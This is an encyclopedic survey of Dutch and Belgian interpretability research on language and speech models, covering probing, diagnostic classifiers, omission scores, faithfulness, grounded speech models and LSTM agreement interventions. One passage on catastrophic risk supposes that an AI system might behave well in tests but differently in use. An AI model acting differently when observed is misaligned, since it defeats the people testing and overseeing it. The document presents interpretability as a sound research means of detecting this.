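# Dutch and Belgian university groups on the interpretability of language and neural models

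## The groups, and what it means to interpret a neural language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps over many examples. Programmers don't write in rules for things like the English plural, so a network can handle language well without its builders knowing what it has learned. Since about 2015, university groups in the Netherlands and Belgium have worked on this problem for networks that process text and speech. Some of the Belgian groups study interpretability more broadly, for any model that makes predictions about people, or build systems in which part of the reasoning is explicit from the start.

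### Who works where

The University of Amsterdam's work centres on the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). Willem (Jelle) Zuidema, a computational linguist, has a lab there that applies interpretability methods to language, speech and vision-language models, according to ILLC's *Our research*. Ana Lucic and Erman Acar belong to both the ILLC and the university's Informatics Institute. Lucic works on interpretable machine learning, and Acar works on explainable AI in finance and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic or explicit rules. ILLC's *People* also lists Ivan Titov of the University of Edinburgh as an affiliate. At the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU), Antske Fokkens studies methodology in computational linguistics. She and Lisa Beinborn supervise Jonathan Kamp's doctoral work on methods for scoring how much a model relied on each word.

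At Tilburg University, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała build models that learn language from speech and images, and study the representations these models form. At Radboud University in Nijmegen, Louis ten Bosch specializes in speech recognition and models of human listening, and Iris Hendrickx works on text mining. ILLC's *Members* has profiles of all four. In Groningen, Arianna Bisazza leads InCLow, a team working on language technology that works across many languages. Researchers also move between these universities. Jaap Jumelet, for example, did doctoral research under Zuidema in Amsterdam and now works in Groningen. The Dutch groups have also collaborated in the InDeep consortium since 2021.

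In Belgium, Luc De Raedt and Giuseppe Marra work on neurosymbolic AI at KU Leuven. Miryam de Lhoneux directs LAGoM NLP there, a lab for multilingual language processing. At Ghent University, Chris Develder and Thomas Demeester lead the Text-to-Knowledge research cluster. In *Short bio & research interests*, Demeester describes its work as covering language processing for the media, health, economics and law. David Martens, at the University of Antwerp, develops explanations for prediction models in fields such as credit scoring and recruitment. Also in Antwerp, Walter Daelemans is research director of the computational linguistics group of CLiPS. In 1997 he founded a centre in Tilburg that was early in applying machine learning to language.

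### One sentence in two kinds of network

A neural language model is a network trained to predict words from their context. Given the opening *The key to the cabinets*, it assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The grammatical continuation is *is*, because the verb agrees with *key*, but the nearest noun, *cabinets*, is plural and favours *are*. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the reverse case, *The keys to the cabinet*, and calls a noun like *cabinets* an agreement attractor. The construction interests linguists because the simple rule "agree with the most recent noun" gives the wrong answer. To choose the correct verb form in general, a system has to identify the subject, however many words separate it from the verb.

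A recurrent network processes the sentence one word at a time. After each word, it computes a hidden state, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), from that word and the previous hidden state: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the vector for the current word and *f* is the same learned function at every step. When the network reaches the verb, it has access to the word *key* only through the hidden state, so any information that the subject is singular must have survived three updates, for *to*, *the* and *cabinets*. Most of the early studies used a type of recurrent network called the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a separate memory cell and learned gates that control how much old information stays. Networks usually stack several layers, each with its own hidden state.

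The transformer, the design behind current language models, drops the word-by-word chain. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, it processes all the words of the input in parallel, and a mechanism named self-attention weighs the different parts of the sequence while it handles each word. Every word has its own hidden state at every layer. To update the one for *cabinets*, the layer computes a vector *v* from each word it can draw on and adds these up in proportion: Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. The numbers *α*ⱼ are the attention weights. None is negative and together they sum to one, so each is the share that one word's vector gets in the blend. In a model that predicts the next word, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier words, which means that *cabinets* can take information from *key* in a single step, with nothing to carry across the words between. The layer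 then adds the blend to what the hidden state already held. Researchers use the term context mixing for this whole process of blending other words into one word's vector. A large attention weight does not by itself mean a large contribution, since a vector *v* of very small numbers adds little even at a high share. (Strictly, transformers operate on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

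### Four kinds of question

The least invasive way to study such a model is to observe its behaviour on test sentences. The experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives to *is* and *are* after *The key to the cabinets*. The two sentences form a minimal pair, which means that they differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) builds its items in sets of four, such as *The farmer near the clerks knows/know* and *The farmers near the clerk know/knows*, and counts a success only when the model gives the right verb the higher probability for both the singular and the plural subject. Without that condition, a model that always favoured singular verbs would pass half the time. Researchers who compare models with human readers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability.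 People also make agreement errors because of attractors such as *cabinets*, and in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) a low surprisal at *are* in *The key to the cabinets are rusty* counts as a sign that the model has made the same kind of error.

Behavioural tests can answer many questions about a model. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM directly to predict the verb's number and tested it on about 1.2 million sentences from Wikipedia. Its error rate was 0.83% overall, 6.5% when the subject was singular and the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and 17.6% with four attractors. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, so they concluded that word prediction was too weak a signal for learning this kind of grammar. Studies about two years later, in 2018, overturned that conclusion.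 *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) credits them with firmly establishing that LSTMs trained on word prediction alone can reach near-human performance.

Accuracy figures don't show how the network chooses the verb. To find out what information its hidden states encode, researchers use a probe, or diagnostic classifier. They run many sentences through the model, store the hidden states, label each with the property of interest (here, singular or plural) and train a small second model to predict the label from the hidden state. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the hidden states. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this in Amsterdam with a two-layer LSTM. A probe on the upper layer's hidden states recovered grammatical number with an average accuracy of 90% on sentences where the LSTM preferred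 the right verb, and 62% where it preferred the wrong one. The LSTM's errors therefore coincided with degraded information about number in its hidden states. ILLC dates its first paper on the method to 2016 and notes that two other papers proposed very similar ideas at about the same time. Most researchers now call the method "probing".

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. An intervention tests for this by changing part of the internal state and observing the effect on the output. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM just after the subject (after *key*, in the running example), shifted its hidden state and memory cell slightly so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct grammatical number, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence. The share of test sentences with the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the sentences,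 which keep the grammar but replace the words, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe found, but weaker evidence that the method could correct errors in practice, because the experimenters supplied the correct number themselves.

Feature attribution starts with the input and scores each word by how much it contributed to a particular output. One simple version removes a word and measures how much the gap between the probabilities of *is* and *are* changes. If the model follows the grammar, *key* should have a high score. Attribution requires no prior hypothesis about what the network encodes, whereas a probe can only find the property its designer chose to look for. In a transformer, attention weights are a convenient substitute for attribution scores because the model already computes them. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects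 of syncretism on agreement attraction* reports Ryu and Lewis's argument that the attraction error is stronger when more attention goes to the attractor relative to the true subject. It is less clear whether attention weights should be treated as explanations. In *Interpretability in Natural Language Processing*, Kamp describes the subject of the VU project as the biases in both language models and the approaches meant to explain them. Biases in the approaches are easy to overlook because an attribution method returns scores for any sentence, even when those scores have little to do with the computation.

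### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model's choice can be false even if any linguist would accept it. Suppose a tool highlights *key* as the reason the model chose *is*. The model may instead have defaulted to the singular or relied only on the sequence of nouns. In the Wikipedia data of Linzen and colleagues, 32% of subjects were plural, so a system that always answered "singular" would be right about two times in three. A system given only the nouns, in order, without the words that mark sentence structure, was right in about 95% of cases.

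*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a second network trained on explanations written by people will produce fluent, sensible explanations that may not describe the model being explained. The paper argues that confusing the two properties is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

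Models are right for the wrong reasons often enough for this to matter. LAGoM NLP's *Publications* summarises a study in which Elke Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) probed BERT, a widely studied transformer, as it learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that BERT learned shortcuts based on superficial syntactic cues. The shortcuts were absent before training on this task, developed as the training set grew, and were stronger in some of the layers near the output. An explanation of BERT's answers might seem convincing even if it left these shortcuts out.

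Faithfulness is difficult to measure because there is no record of the model's "real reasons" to check an explanation against. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation highlights to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Neurosymbolic systems avoid part of the difficulty. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), De Raedt said that when a system derives its answer by logic, the proof is in a sense the explanation. He added that this does not let anyone look deep inside the neural network that provides input to the logic, so the faithful part of the explanation covers only the logic.

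### What the explanations are for

Much of the Dutch work aims to advance the study of language itself. One of ILLC's long-term goals is to "give back" to linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience, from which the lab took many of its ideas, for instance by providing existence proofs of how a network of neurons might carry out a cognitive function. One of the two guiding questions at InCLow, in Groningen, is what building language technology can teach us about human language. If a network with no built-in grammar learns agreement from text, then text contains enough information for a learner of that type, but we need separate evidence to tell whether children learn in the same way.

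Other projects aim to explain a model's decisions to the people they affect and to regulators. Someone refused credit may want to know why, and University of Antwerp's *Explaining predictive models* points out that European data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". InDeep includes tasks of this kind in legal and medical text mining. *From Insights to Impact* (2025), Gabriele Sarti's Groningen thesis on machine translation, is aimed at professional translators and everyday users. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a Leuven project with Marra and De Raedt on systems that turn raw medical data into probabilities and reason over them with logic programs, so that doctors can inspect the reasons for a sepsis warning. Plausibility has some value of its own here, because an explanation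 nobody can follow is of no use to a patient, but it cannot replace faithfulness.

A third purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm, loss of human control or human extinction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are and how much interpretability could do to prevent them. Those who think it could help argue that a system might behave well in every test but differently in use, and that inspecting its internal computation could reveal what the tests miss. This concern has been most prominent in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by its internal causal steps. The term also names a community that grew up around AI safety, largely apart from the language researchers in these groups.

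Dutch researchers have since taken up these methods. *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues, 2025) is by researchers in Nijmegen, Eindhoven and Amsterdam. One of them, Angela van Sprang, also gave a workshop talk in October 2025 on concept bottleneck models, networks that must first predict named human concepts and then derive their answer from those. According to InDeep's *Events*, the talk presented these models as tools for improved oversight of AI. A researcher who uses the word "oversight" could mean either checking a medical classifier or keeping control of a system far more capable than its operators.

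## Tilburg's networks that learned language from pictures and speech, 2015 to 2017

The Tilburg group came to interpretability from the study of how children learn language. Children hear speech while they look at the world, and they have to find the words in it and work out what they mean without transcripts or grammar labels. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) describe a learner who sees someone point at a scene and say *Look, the monkeys're playing*. The learner should update her understanding so that hearing the phrase again brings a similar scene to mind. Between 2015 and 2017, Grzegorz Chrupała, Afra Alishahi, Ákos Kádár and Lieke Gelderloos trained networks on a simplified version of this task, first with written captions of photographs and later with spoken ones.

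Infants are difficult to study directly. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, points out that experiments usually isolate one aspect of language, although the learning of sounds, words and meanings is interdependent. Researchers can study these aspects together in a computer model, because it has to specify every step from the input to the outcome. The first serious attempts date from around 2000. According to Chrupała (2021), in *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, an early model by Deb Roy and Alex Pentland learned fewer than 20 pairings of a word with a shape, from recordings of adults playing with infants and 42 objects. Work then stalled for about ten years, probably because datasets were small and private and the models needed many hand-coded parts. Large public collections of captioned photographs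 later revived it.

### Predicting the picture from the caption

Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015), in *Learning language through pictures*, introduced Imaginet, a model with two recurrent pathways. Both use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble the LSTM but have no separate memory cell. The pathways process the same caption word by word and share one table of word vectors. The textual pathway is an ordinary neural language model that predicts the next word at each step. The visual pathway predicts only after the last word, and its output is a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents the photograph. The correct vector comes from a separate network already trained to recognise objects in images. The captions and photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with about five captions per image.

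Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, *L* = *αL*ᵀ + (1 − *α*)*L*ⱽ. *L*ᵀ is the average surprisal of the words in the caption. *L*ⱽ is the mean squared difference between the image vector predicted from the caption and the vector of the matching photograph. The model trains only on the image task when *α* is 0 and only on the language task when it is 1. The full model used 0.1. The two pathways share word vectors, so each task also affects the other pathway's input.

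To test the word vectors, the Tilburg researchers compared them with human ratings of how related two words are. On a benchmark of 3,000 word pairs, the correlation was 0.57 for a model trained only on images, 0.53 for one trained only on text and 0.63 for the full model, so the two signals were partly complementary. A linear regression from word counts to image vectors reached 0.23. The full model and the image-only model also used word order, since both found the right photograph more often from a normal caption than from a scrambled one. In a caption about *kitchen utensils*, for example, the full model treated *utensils* as the topic, but *kitchen* after scrambling. Word order was useful to the image-only model only because it affects what a caption depicts.

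Imaginet's image prediction also proved useful in machine translation. *Imagination improves Multimodal Translation* (2017) added it as a second training task to encourage the translation system to form grounded representations of the source sentence.

### The omission score

Imaginet offered a convenient comparison for interpretability, since two networks with the same captions and word vectors had learned different tasks. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, measured how much each word contributed to a pathway's representation of the sentence. They took the hidden state at the end of the sentence, removed one word, ran the network again and compared the two vectors:

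omission(*i*, *S*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*S*), *h*(*S* without word *i*))

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a word scores 0 if removing it leaves the direction of the sentence's vector unchanged. Suppose, with invented vectors of only two numbers, that *the black dog is running* gives (3, 4). If removing *black* gives (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96 and *black* scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If removing *dog* gives (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60 and *dog* scores 0.40. This method is a form of feature attribution, and it works for any network that turns a sentence into a single vector.

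In the visual pathway, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while function words such as *the* and *of* scored low. For one caption, the highest-scoring word was *pizza*, and the pathway retrieved a picture of a pizza on a plate. Without that word, it retrieved a picture of a table with salad-like dishes. The textual pathway's scores were more even. It was more sensitive than the visual pathway to prepositions, determiners and particles, which help predict the next word but give little information about a picture.

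Part of this pattern depends only on which word was removed, which explained 48% of the variance in the visual pathway's scores and 38% in the textual pathway's. Grammatical function and position explained some of the rest. In the visual pathway, the same noun usually scored high as the subject of a sentence and low as a modifier, like *clock* in *clock tower*. *Water* was an exception, presumably because a water balloon looks different from other balloons. Words at the start of a caption also had extra weight in this pathway. Captions tend to begin with the main object, as in *two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah*. In the textual pathway, later words had more weight, as expected for a language model whose state is read at the end of the sentence.

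Kádár and colleagues had thought that predicting an image might require general language understanding, which would give all content words high scores. The low scores for verbs suggested otherwise, and they concluded that the task was not well suited to learning verbs. The score also has a weakness, because removing a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence of a kind absent from the training data, and some of the change in the vector may come from the unfamiliar sentence structure instead of the lost meaning.

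They also looked at single hidden units by collecting the phrases that activated each unit most strongly. One unit in the visual pathway responded to phrases about home electronics, such as cables and camera parts. One in the textual pathway responded to a word for a vehicle followed by a verb of movement, as in *other cars driving*. Across all units, the textual pathway was more closely associated with grammatical patterns than the visual pathway was.

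### From words to phonemes to sound

Unlike a child, Imaginet received language already divided into words. As an intermediate step, Gelderloos and Chrupała converted the COCO captions into phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, and deleted the word boundaries. They trained a stack of three GRU layers to predict the image vector from these phonemes. The model ranked the correct photograph in the top five for 18.0% of captions, compared with 15.8% for a model that only added up word vectors and 20.5% for a GRU that received whole words.

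They then examined each layer separately. They used a probe to try to detect which phonemes came just before a word boundary. They also measured whether words with similar hidden states were similar in sound (how many phonemes must change to turn one word into the other) or in meaning (as rated by people).

| Layer | Word-boundary accuracy | Correlation with difference in phonemes | Correlation with human ratings of meaning |
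|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 0.88 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −0.24 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.15 | 0.28 |

Higher layers encoded less about form and more about meaning. In predicting boundaries, always answering "no boundary" was right 71% of the time, and a simple classifier that saw only the current and previous phoneme reached 0.87. The lowest layer therefore held about as much information about boundaries as two adjacent phonemes.

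The next model, described in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal* (Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2017), took recorded speech as input. Each recording was divided into overlapping 25-millisecond slices that started 10 milliseconds apart, and a few numbers described the frequencies in each slice. A convolutional layer combined neighbouring slices and shortened the series. Its output went through four or five recurrent layers of a type closely related to the GRU. The model then averaged the top layer over time, using learned weights, to produce one vector for the whole utterance. A separate linear transformation mapped the photograph's vector into the same space.

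Training no longer asked the network to reproduce the image vector. The new objective required a matching utterance *u* and image *i* to be closer than any mismatched pair by a margin *m*:

Σ₍ᵤ,ᵢ₎ ( Σᵤ′ max[0, *m* + *d*(*u*, *i*) − *d*(*u*′, *i*)] + Σᵢ′ max[0, *m* + *d*(*u*, *i*) − *d*(*u*, *i*′)] )

In this formula, *d* is one minus the cosine, *u*′ is an utterance that describes some other image, and *i*′ is an image that *u* does not describe. With a margin of 0.2, a matching pair at distance 0.3 and a mismatched pair at 0.4 give an error of 0.1. Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the mismatched pair apart until the gap between the two distances reaches 0.2, after which the comparison adds nothing to the error.

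One dataset, Flickr8K, has 8,000 photographs with five captions each, which 183 people read aloud, for about 46 hours of speech. For the other, COCO, the researchers used Google's text-to-speech service, which produced 601 hours in a single voice for 123,287 images, according to Chrupała's survey. The speech model ranked the right photograph in its top ten for 25.3% of the human utterances, compared with 17.9% for an earlier convolutional model and 49.4% for a similar network given written words. On the synthetic speech the figure was 44.4%, against 56.5% for written words. Chrupała and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to the larger dataset and the cleaner speech, but both changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The speech model did better than the text model on some misspelled captions. For example, it found the right picture for *a yellow and white birtd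 is in flight*, while the text model returned an irrelevant one.

### Where the sound and the meaning were

Several probes showed what the recurrent layers had extracted from the sound. One predicted whether a given word occurred in an utterance, a task where chance was 50%. It was 79% accurate on synthetic speech, using the fourth of five layers, and 65% accurate on human speech, using the third of four. Another test used 34 pairs of words that sound the same, such as *sale* and *sail*, which a classifier can tell apart only from context. Overall, it did this better with hidden states from higher layers. The layers' agreement with human judgements of sentence similarity rose up to the fourth layer and fell at the fifth, perhaps because the top layer had become too specialised to COCO captions.

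Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, looked for phonemes in the model trained on synthetic COCO. In their main test, they gave the network three syllables, for example *be*, *me* and *my*, and checked whether the vector for *my* was closer to *me*, with which it shares a consonant, than to *be*. Across 34,288 such triples, accuracy was 72% for the raw sound features and 73% for the convolutional layer. It rose to 83% and 84% in the first two recurrent layers, then fell to 80%, 77% and 75% in the next three. Accuracy for the final utterance vector was 67%, lower than for the raw features.

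A probe that identified phonemes directly also did best on the first two recurrent layers. The researchers then grouped phonemes by how similar their hidden states were in the first recurrent layer. The groups largely matched linguists' classes, such as vowels and nasals. Some vowels made with rounded lips ended up near *b* and *g*, which share features of lip or tongue position with those vowels.

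The last experiment used 25 pairs of synonyms. Alishahi and colleagues synthesised each sentence twice, once with each word of a pair, and trained a classifier to tell which word had occurred. It made few errors on any of the recurrent layers, so even the top layer retained information about sound. The error rate was much higher on the utterance vector, so the weighted average that produced this vector had removed much of the difference in sound between synonyms.

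Several tests showed the same general ordering from sound to meaning, which makes it fairly convincing. The size of the phoneme probe's improvement from the raw input to the recurrent layers is harder to interpret, because the probe received 13 numbers from the input and 512 from each recurrent layer. The Tilburg group later found that a probe can recover phonemes with high accuracy even from an untrained network.

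### What later work changed

The clearest limitation was the synthetic speech, which had one voice, a steady tempo and no background noise. Alishahi and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that there were too few human recordings available to train such a model reliably. Better networks reduced the problem, raising the top-ten score on Flickr8K from 25.3% to 37.6% in 2019, in work by Merkx, Frank and Ernestus, and to 40.2% in 2021. Larger collections of human speech also appeared, including one with 400,000 spontaneous descriptions of photographs by 2,683 speakers. Chrupała notes that spontaneous speech is closer to what a child hears, but that many of the analyses the 2017 papers relied on are impossible without transcripts.

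Captions describe what is in an image, whereas parents often talk about things that are out of sight. Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022), in *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, therefore trained a model on ten hours of dialogue from the children's cartoon, in which the characters often discuss past events or plans. They tested it on the narrator, whose voice was absent from the training data, so the model could not rely on matching characters' voices to their pictures. Given a clip of the narrator's speech and 100 video clips, it ranked the right video in the top ten 73% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In pairs of clips whose transcripts differed in one word, such as *Peppa loves jumping* and *George loves jumping*, accuracy was 80% for nouns and 79% for verbs. Models trained on photographs had done worse on verbs, but movement does not seem to explain the improvement, since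 shuffling the video frames hardly changed the score.

In addition to the ten hours of cartoons, the model needed a speech network that had already learned from unlabelled recordings and a video network already trained to recognise actions. Without either, its accuracy on the word pairs fell to 56%, slightly above chance. Nikolaus and colleagues called their way of combining the two kinds of learning "rather simplistic", because children learn from speech and vision at the same time.

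The 2017 experiments did not include a comparable speech network trained without images, so they could not show how much the images contributed to meaning. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) made that comparison with newer speech models. Training with images brought the speech models' word representations closer overall to those of text models, but made words with related meanings cluster less well.

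Paired images and speech are also useful for languages with few or no transcripts. In *Connecting Speech to Words through Images*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) used automatic captions to find recordings likely to contain the same word, then aligned the recordings to locate it. Their method found spoken English words better than a strong neural baseline did, and they propose trying it next on languages without transcripts.

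## Diagnostic classifiers and grammar in recurrent networks, 2016 to 2019

The Tilburg probes tested for properties that linguists can label in advance, such as phonemes and word boundaries. In Amsterdam, Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema wanted to know which procedure a network follows to reach its answer. In *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen et al., 2016), they proposed writing down candidate procedures, working out which values each would have to store after every word, and training a probe to predict those values from the hidden states. They extended the work in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes et al., 2017). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the earlier idea of training a classifier on a model's vectors to two studies of word vectors from 2015.

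### A language with known meanings

It is difficult to identify the procedure a network uses to process natural language. Hupkes (2020) points out in the doctoral thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that a network may score well through shortcuts that ignore sentence structure, so a good score is weak evidence that it has learned the structure. The Amsterdam researchers therefore used an arithmetic language with 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, *plus*, *minus* and the two brackets. Every expression is fully bracketed, and its meaning is its value. Moving the brackets can change the value, as in ( ( 8 - 5 ) - 7 ), which is −4, and ( 8 - ( 5 - 7 ) ), which is 10.

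The training set had 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). The test expressions had one to nine numbers, so four lengths were new to the networks. The recurrent networks read one symbol at a time, and their only information about an expression's structure came from the brackets, which they read like any other symbol. An expression with nine numbers is 33 symbols long. Each symbol was a two-dimensional vector, the hidden state had 15 units, and a linear layer computed the answer from the final hidden state.

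Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks, which have no gates, and 20 GRUs, the gated type that Imaginet used. Three of the simple networks failed even on expressions with three numbers, and it is unclear what the others learned. Most of the GRUs generalised well, and their error grew slowly as expressions got longer, including at lengths absent from training. Hupkes later found similar results for LSTMs.

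For comparison, the researchers also trained networks that are given the bracket structure. Such a network starts with the innermost brackets and combines a left part, an operator and a right part into one vector, **p** = tanh(**W**[**x**₁; **x**₂; **x**₃] + **b**). Because the design fixes the procedure, the researchers only had to find out how the network carries it out. The vectors had just two numbers, so they could draw every step. The matrix **W** moved left and right parts onto two lines almost at right angles to each other. Adding the operator's vector then pushed the sum towards one of two edges of the plane, depending on whether the operation was addition or subtraction, and tanh brought it back into the range from −1 to 1. Six of the eight networks were 98% to 99% accurate at judging whether one expression was smaller than, equal to or larger than another, while the other two performed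 at chance.

Drawings were much less helpful for a GRU with 15 units and several gates. Two units changed sharply whenever the network was supposed to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them barely affected the answer. Inspecting drawings also misses information spread over many units.

### Two ways to work out a sum

The recursive strategy works out each bracket before combining it with anything outside. For the expression ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), it computes 5 − 7 = −2, then −2 − 2 = −4, and finally 8 − (−4) = 12. Because the 8 comes first, the strategy has to store the 8 and the minus sign after it until the inner brackets are finished.

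The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears, giving running totals of 8, 3, 10 and 12. It must track the current mode, plus or minus, which determines whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it. In the example, the first minus sign sets the mode to minus, so the strategy subtracts 5. The second flips it to plus, so it adds 7. The closing bracket then restores minus, the third minus sign flips it to plus again, and the strategy adds 2. If the first operator were a plus sign, the strategy would subtract the 2, and the answer would be 4.

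The table shows what each strategy holds after every symbol.

| Symbol read | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | + |
| - | 8 | 0 | 8 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 8 | 8 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 8, 0 | 8 | − |
| 5 | 5 | 0, 8, 0 | 3 | − |
| - | 5 | 0, 8, 0 | 3 | + |
| 7 | −2 | 0, 8, 0 | 10 | + |
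| ) | −2 | 0, 8 | 10 | − |
| - | −2 | 0, 8 | 10 | + |
| 2 | −4 | 0, 8 | 12 | + |
| ) | 12 | 0 | 12 | − |
| ) | 12 | none | 12 | + |

Both strategies give the right answer, so the network's output doesn't show which one it uses. But after the 7, a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −2 somewhere in its hidden state, and one that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 10.

### Testing the strategies

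Diagnostic classification uses this difference to test which strategy better describes a trained network. The researcher runs each strategy on many expressions and records the value it should hold after each symbol, as in a column of the table. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each strategy to predict these values from the network's hidden state at each step. The strategy whose values are easier to predict is the better description.

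Hupkes and colleagues used a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the 15 units. A more powerful probe might compute the running total from traces of the input, so its success would be weak evidence that the GRU computes it.

The cumulative strategy fit the network much better than the recursive one. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A classifier for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine. The 0.52 correlation is weak evidence that the network also used the recursive strategy, because the current result and the running total in the table are the same after five of the 13 symbols. Even a purely cumulative network would therefore match the recursive values some of the time.

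The cumulative strategy suits the task. It stores no intermediate results, so it demands less of a 15-unit memory, and it keeps a running total that a linear output layer can read at the end.

The fit was imperfect, though. The classifiers did well on left-branching expressions such as ( ( ( 1 - 2 ) - 3 ) - 4 ) and poorly on right-branching ones such as ( 1 - ( 2 - ( 3 - 4 ) ) ), which the GRU itself also found much harder. Veldhoen and colleagues had first thought this was consistent with the cumulative strategy, because left-branching expressions can be processed locally. The 2017 paper argued the opposite, because all the closing brackets in a right-branching expression come at the end, so the strategy never needs the modes it has saved. Both observations are correct. In the left-branching example, each number takes the sign in front of it. In the right-branching one, every minus sign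 reverses everything after it, so the network has to keep flipping its mode, even though it never has to restore an old one. The GRU seems to have been worse at this flipping than the written-out strategy, which never makes a mistake.

The predicted values also changed a little at every symbol, whereas the cumulative strategy's totals jump only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU follows this strategy only roughly and probably integrates information more gradually.

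### Where an LSTM loses the subject's number

Giulianelli and colleagues then applied the method to a network trained on real text. They used an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which Kristina Gulordava and others had trained on Wikipedia. The other studies of grammar in this section use the same model, so together they describe one network in unusual detail.

Giulianelli and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether the subject was singular or plural from the hidden state, the memory cell and each of the three gates, in both layers of the LSTM. The upper layer was more informative throughout. On sentences where the LSTM gave the higher probability to the correct verb form, classifier accuracy was 91% for the upper memory cell and 76% for the lower one. On sentences where it gave the higher probability to the wrong form, accuracy fell to 65% and 58%.

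The researchers used a technique from neuroscience to find out when the information disappeared. They chose sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb three words after that, as in *The key to the cabinets over there is*. They trained a separate classifier for each position and tested each one at every position. If the network stored number the same way throughout the sentence, a classifier trained at *key* should also work at *over*.

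Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions, while those trained on the words in between worked at each other's positions. The LSTM therefore stored grammatical number in at least two ways, with one form around the subject and a more stable one through the middle of the sentence. Training one classifier on all positions together can easily hide this difference.

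The same test showed that when the LSTM made an error, it had often encoded the subject's number badly from the start. In these sentences, the classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the following word, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance, which usually means that a classifier has picked up something systematic, in this case probably the attractor's number. In sentences the LSTM got right, the attractor caused only a small dip in accuracy.

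### Repairing the hidden state

Giulianelli and colleagues intervened just after the subject because that is where the trouble began. They measured the classifier's error *E* against the correct number and used its gradient to shift the hidden state:

**h**′ = **h** − *η* ∂*E*/∂**h**, with *η* = 0.5

They made the same change to the memory cell in both layers. The derivative gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the state towards the correct side of the classifier's boundary between singular and plural.

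One of their examples is *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*. Before the intervention, the LSTM slightly preferred *suggest*, with a log-probability of −5.70 against −5.75 for *suggests*. Afterwards, *suggests* scored −5.69 and *suggest* −6.44. The scores of the words in between hardly changed, with *2003*, for example, going from −3.95 to −3.97.

The change raised accuracy on ordinary sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%, which reduced errors by about a third. On nonsense sentences, it reduced errors by about a sixth. Classifiers at later positions also became more accurate, including those trained on the gates, which the researchers had not modified, so the correction had spread through the network's computation.

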